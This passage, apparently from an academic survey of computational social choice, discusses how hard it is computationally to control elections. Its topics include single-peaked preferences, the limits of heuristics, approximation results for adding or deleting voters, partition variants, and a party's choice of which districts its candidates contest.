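- a over b: 2 − x + y − z

In one pattern, c has a strong chain through a to b, and the weak link in the chains back to c is b's victory over c. This holds when b's margin over c is no larger than either of the other two margins, which simplifies to x ≥ z + 1 and y ≥ z + 1. The smallest solution deletes one voter from each of the first two groups, after which all three candidates win.

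Some researchers recommended ranked pairs over Schulze because ranked pairs resisted more kinds of attack. That advantage disappears when there are few candidates. Still, fixed-parameter tractability does not guarantee a practical algorithm. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, but ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million, and the number of patterns grows as well. Bui and colleagues warn that some algorithms of this kind lose their appeal even for fairly small parameter values.

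### When the candidates stand on a line

The voters' preferences can also remove the hardness, even with many candidates. Suppose the candidates are ordered along a line, such as from political left to right. Preferences are *single-peaked* if every voter, comparing two candidates on the same side of their favourite, prefers the nearer one. *The Shield that Never Was* (2009) shows that many NP-hardness results for manipulation and control disappear in such electorates.

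Plurality shows why this can happen. With single-peaked preferences, a voter supports a candidate exactly when the voter prefers that candidate to the nearest running candidate on each side, so candidates further along the line make no difference. But in the Hitting Set election, a candidate's score can depend on any number of others.

This gives a fast method for constructive control by deleting candidates:

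1. Choose which candidates will be p's nearest neighbours. This fixes p's score.
2. Move along the line, choosing which candidate to keep next. Each time, check that the candidate just passed, whose two neighbours are now known, scores less than p.
3. For each possible pair of last two candidates kept, remember only the smallest number of deletions so far.
4. Repeat for every other choice of p's neighbours.

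With 40 candidates, there are only 780 pairs to track for each choice of neighbours, while there are hundreds of billions of possible sets of deletions.

The method relies on every ballot fitting the same line. Real ballots may fit it only roughly, so the result does not prove that control is easy in every election with a left and a right.

### A limit on heuristics

Complexity theorists respond to the good results of search programs by pointing to limits on heuristics, which here means fast algorithms that may give wrong answers. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) discusses theorems that establish such limits. As Fitzsimmons and colleagues summarise the main result, if even one NP-hard problem had a deterministic heuristic with a subexponential error rate, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels from some point upwards would be equal.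 Most researchers believe it does not collapse.

The limit also applies to programs that sometimes answer "don't know". *Average-Case Complexity* notes that replacing each of those answers with an arbitrary one turns such a program into a heuristic.

The result concerns the number of inputs on which a heuristic fails, which can be enormous even when the share of failures is tiny. For example, we can reformat any NP-hard problem so that each original input is preceded by as many zeros as it has bits, and every string not in this format is a no-instance. The new problem is still NP-hard, but an algorithm that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n. For n = 100, that is fewer than one input in a thousand trillion.

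So a heuristic can fail on exponentially many inputs and still almost never fail on the elections that people hold. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Rothe and Schend tested elections with at most 128 candidates and 128 voters, so their results are compatible with it. The theorem guarantees that there are many hard elections, but an organiser can't conclude from it that the next election will be one of them.

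### When a larger attack is good enough

A chair may not need the smallest possible attack. If ten deletions would be enough, a method that finds an attack with 20 may still be useful. Bui and colleagues studied whether such approximation algorithms exist for the standard control problems under plurality, Condorcet and approval voting in the unique-winner model. Of the NP-hard problems, only three have any:

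| Problem | How close a fast algorithm can get to the smallest attack |
|---|---|
| Approval, constructive, adding voters | Within a factor proportional to ln m, where m is the number of candidates |
| Approval, constructive, deleting voters | Within a factor proportional to ln m |
| Plurality, constructive, deleting candidates | Within a factor of m |

To make p win under approval voting by adding voters, the chair must overcome every rival d with at least as many approvals as p. For each one, the chair must add more than s(d) − s(p) voters who approve p but not d, where s counts approvals. Good approximation algorithms already existed for this covering problem, and Bui and colleagues also prove that a substantially better approximation factor is impossible unless P = NP. NP-hardness therefore gives approval voting less protection when the chair can add comfortably more voters than the minimum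 needed than when the chair can add barely enough.

The result for plurality is much less useful to the chair, because the algorithm simply deletes all of p's rivals. Under an unproven conjecture about random networks, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than m^(1/4).

For all the other NP-hard problems, no approximation algorithm exists unless P = NP. Adding voters under Condorcet voting, for example, stays hard even without a limit, so the problem gets no easier for a chair who is willing to add more voters. Partition problems have no limit to relax, and finding a split that works is NP-hard.

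### Is standard partition the right problem?

All these results take the standard control problems as given. But standard partition, with its two groups of any size, fits many real elections poorly, so Erdélyi and colleagues propose three alternatives. They study constructive control in the unique-winner model:

| Model | What changes | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Equipartition | The sizes of the two groups may differ by at most one | No change for PV and RPC under plurality, approval and Condorcet voting |
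| Multipartition | The chair splits the voters into k groups, for a fixed k | Plurality with TE stays in P |
| Partition by groups | Some voters, such as those at the same address, must stay together | Plurality with TE goes from P to NP-complete |

Even where equal sizes leave a problem in P, the algorithm may need to change. Suppose that p has five first places, a has six and b has three, and that b's supporters prefer a to p. In the standard problem under TE, the chair can keep all of p's supporters together. With two groups of seven, this fails, because at least four of a's supporters end up in the other group and a wins it. Erdélyi and colleagues give a split that works:

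| Group | Supporters of p | Supporters of a | Supporters of b | Who advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 0 | p |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 3 | Nobody |

Requiring the two parts to be equal in size (equipartition) makes one problem harder under *weak Condorcet* voting, which elects every candidate who beats or ties each rival head to head. In run-off partition with TP, the chair otherwise needs to test only the split between p and everyone else. Equipartition rules out that split when there are more than three candidates.

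Erdélyi and colleagues use a reduction from Vertex Cover to prove that the problem is then NP-complete. As in the Copeland reduction, there is a candidate for each person and for each friendship. Each friendship candidate beats p and loses only to the two people in that friendship. Candidate p beats everyone else. The chair must therefore put all the friendship candidates in the group without p, together with enough people to eliminate them. Extra candidates adjust the total so that this group has room for only k people, who must include a member of every friendship.

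Requiring the two groups of voters to be equal in size can also make control easier. Erdélyi and colleagues construct an artificial voting rule for which this requirement changes control by partition of voters with TP from NP-complete to solvable in polynomial time.

Plurality elections become hard to control when voters must be added or deleted in groups, because a group can contain supporters of several candidates. Under plurality, adding a block of four voters, one supporting p and one supporting each of three rivals, has the same effect as adding one approval ballot for all four candidates. The exact-cover reduction for adding voters under approval voting therefore also works for plurality, with four voters replacing each approval ballot. Erdélyi and colleagues prove that control by adding voters and control by deleting voters both become NP-complete under plurality when the voters come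 in groups.

### When the districts are already fixed

A party that cannot redraw districts may still be able to choose where its candidates run. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, call this *recampaigning*. Given several districts with known voters and existing candidates, the question is whether the party can assign all its own candidates to districts so that each of them wins. The answer's complexity depends on how many joint winners a district may have if one of the party's candidates wins there:

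| Joint winners allowed | Complexity under plurality | With few districts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In P | In P |
| Up to a fixed number, at least 2 | NP-complete | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Any number | NP-complete | NP-hard even with two districts |

If every winner must win alone, no two of the party's candidates can win the same district. The party can test each candidate in each district separately, then try to assign each candidate a different district they can win. This is a standard matching problem that a fast algorithm can solve, even if each assignment has a cost and the party has a budget.

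If two candidates may win jointly, a candidate's success can depend on who else the party sends to the same district. The party must then find compatible combinations of two candidates and a district. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne prove that this problem is NP-complete under plurality, veto, Borda and every other rule in a broad family of scoring rules, except those that always elect everyone. They know of no natural voting rule for which the choice of winner model changes the complexity of a control problem, but the number of joint winners does change the complexity of recampaigning.

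Parties in single-winner districts therefore face the easy version if they know how each district will vote, but they may not know this. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne give the example of the Australian politician Kristina Keneally, who moved to a different seat in 2022 and lost.
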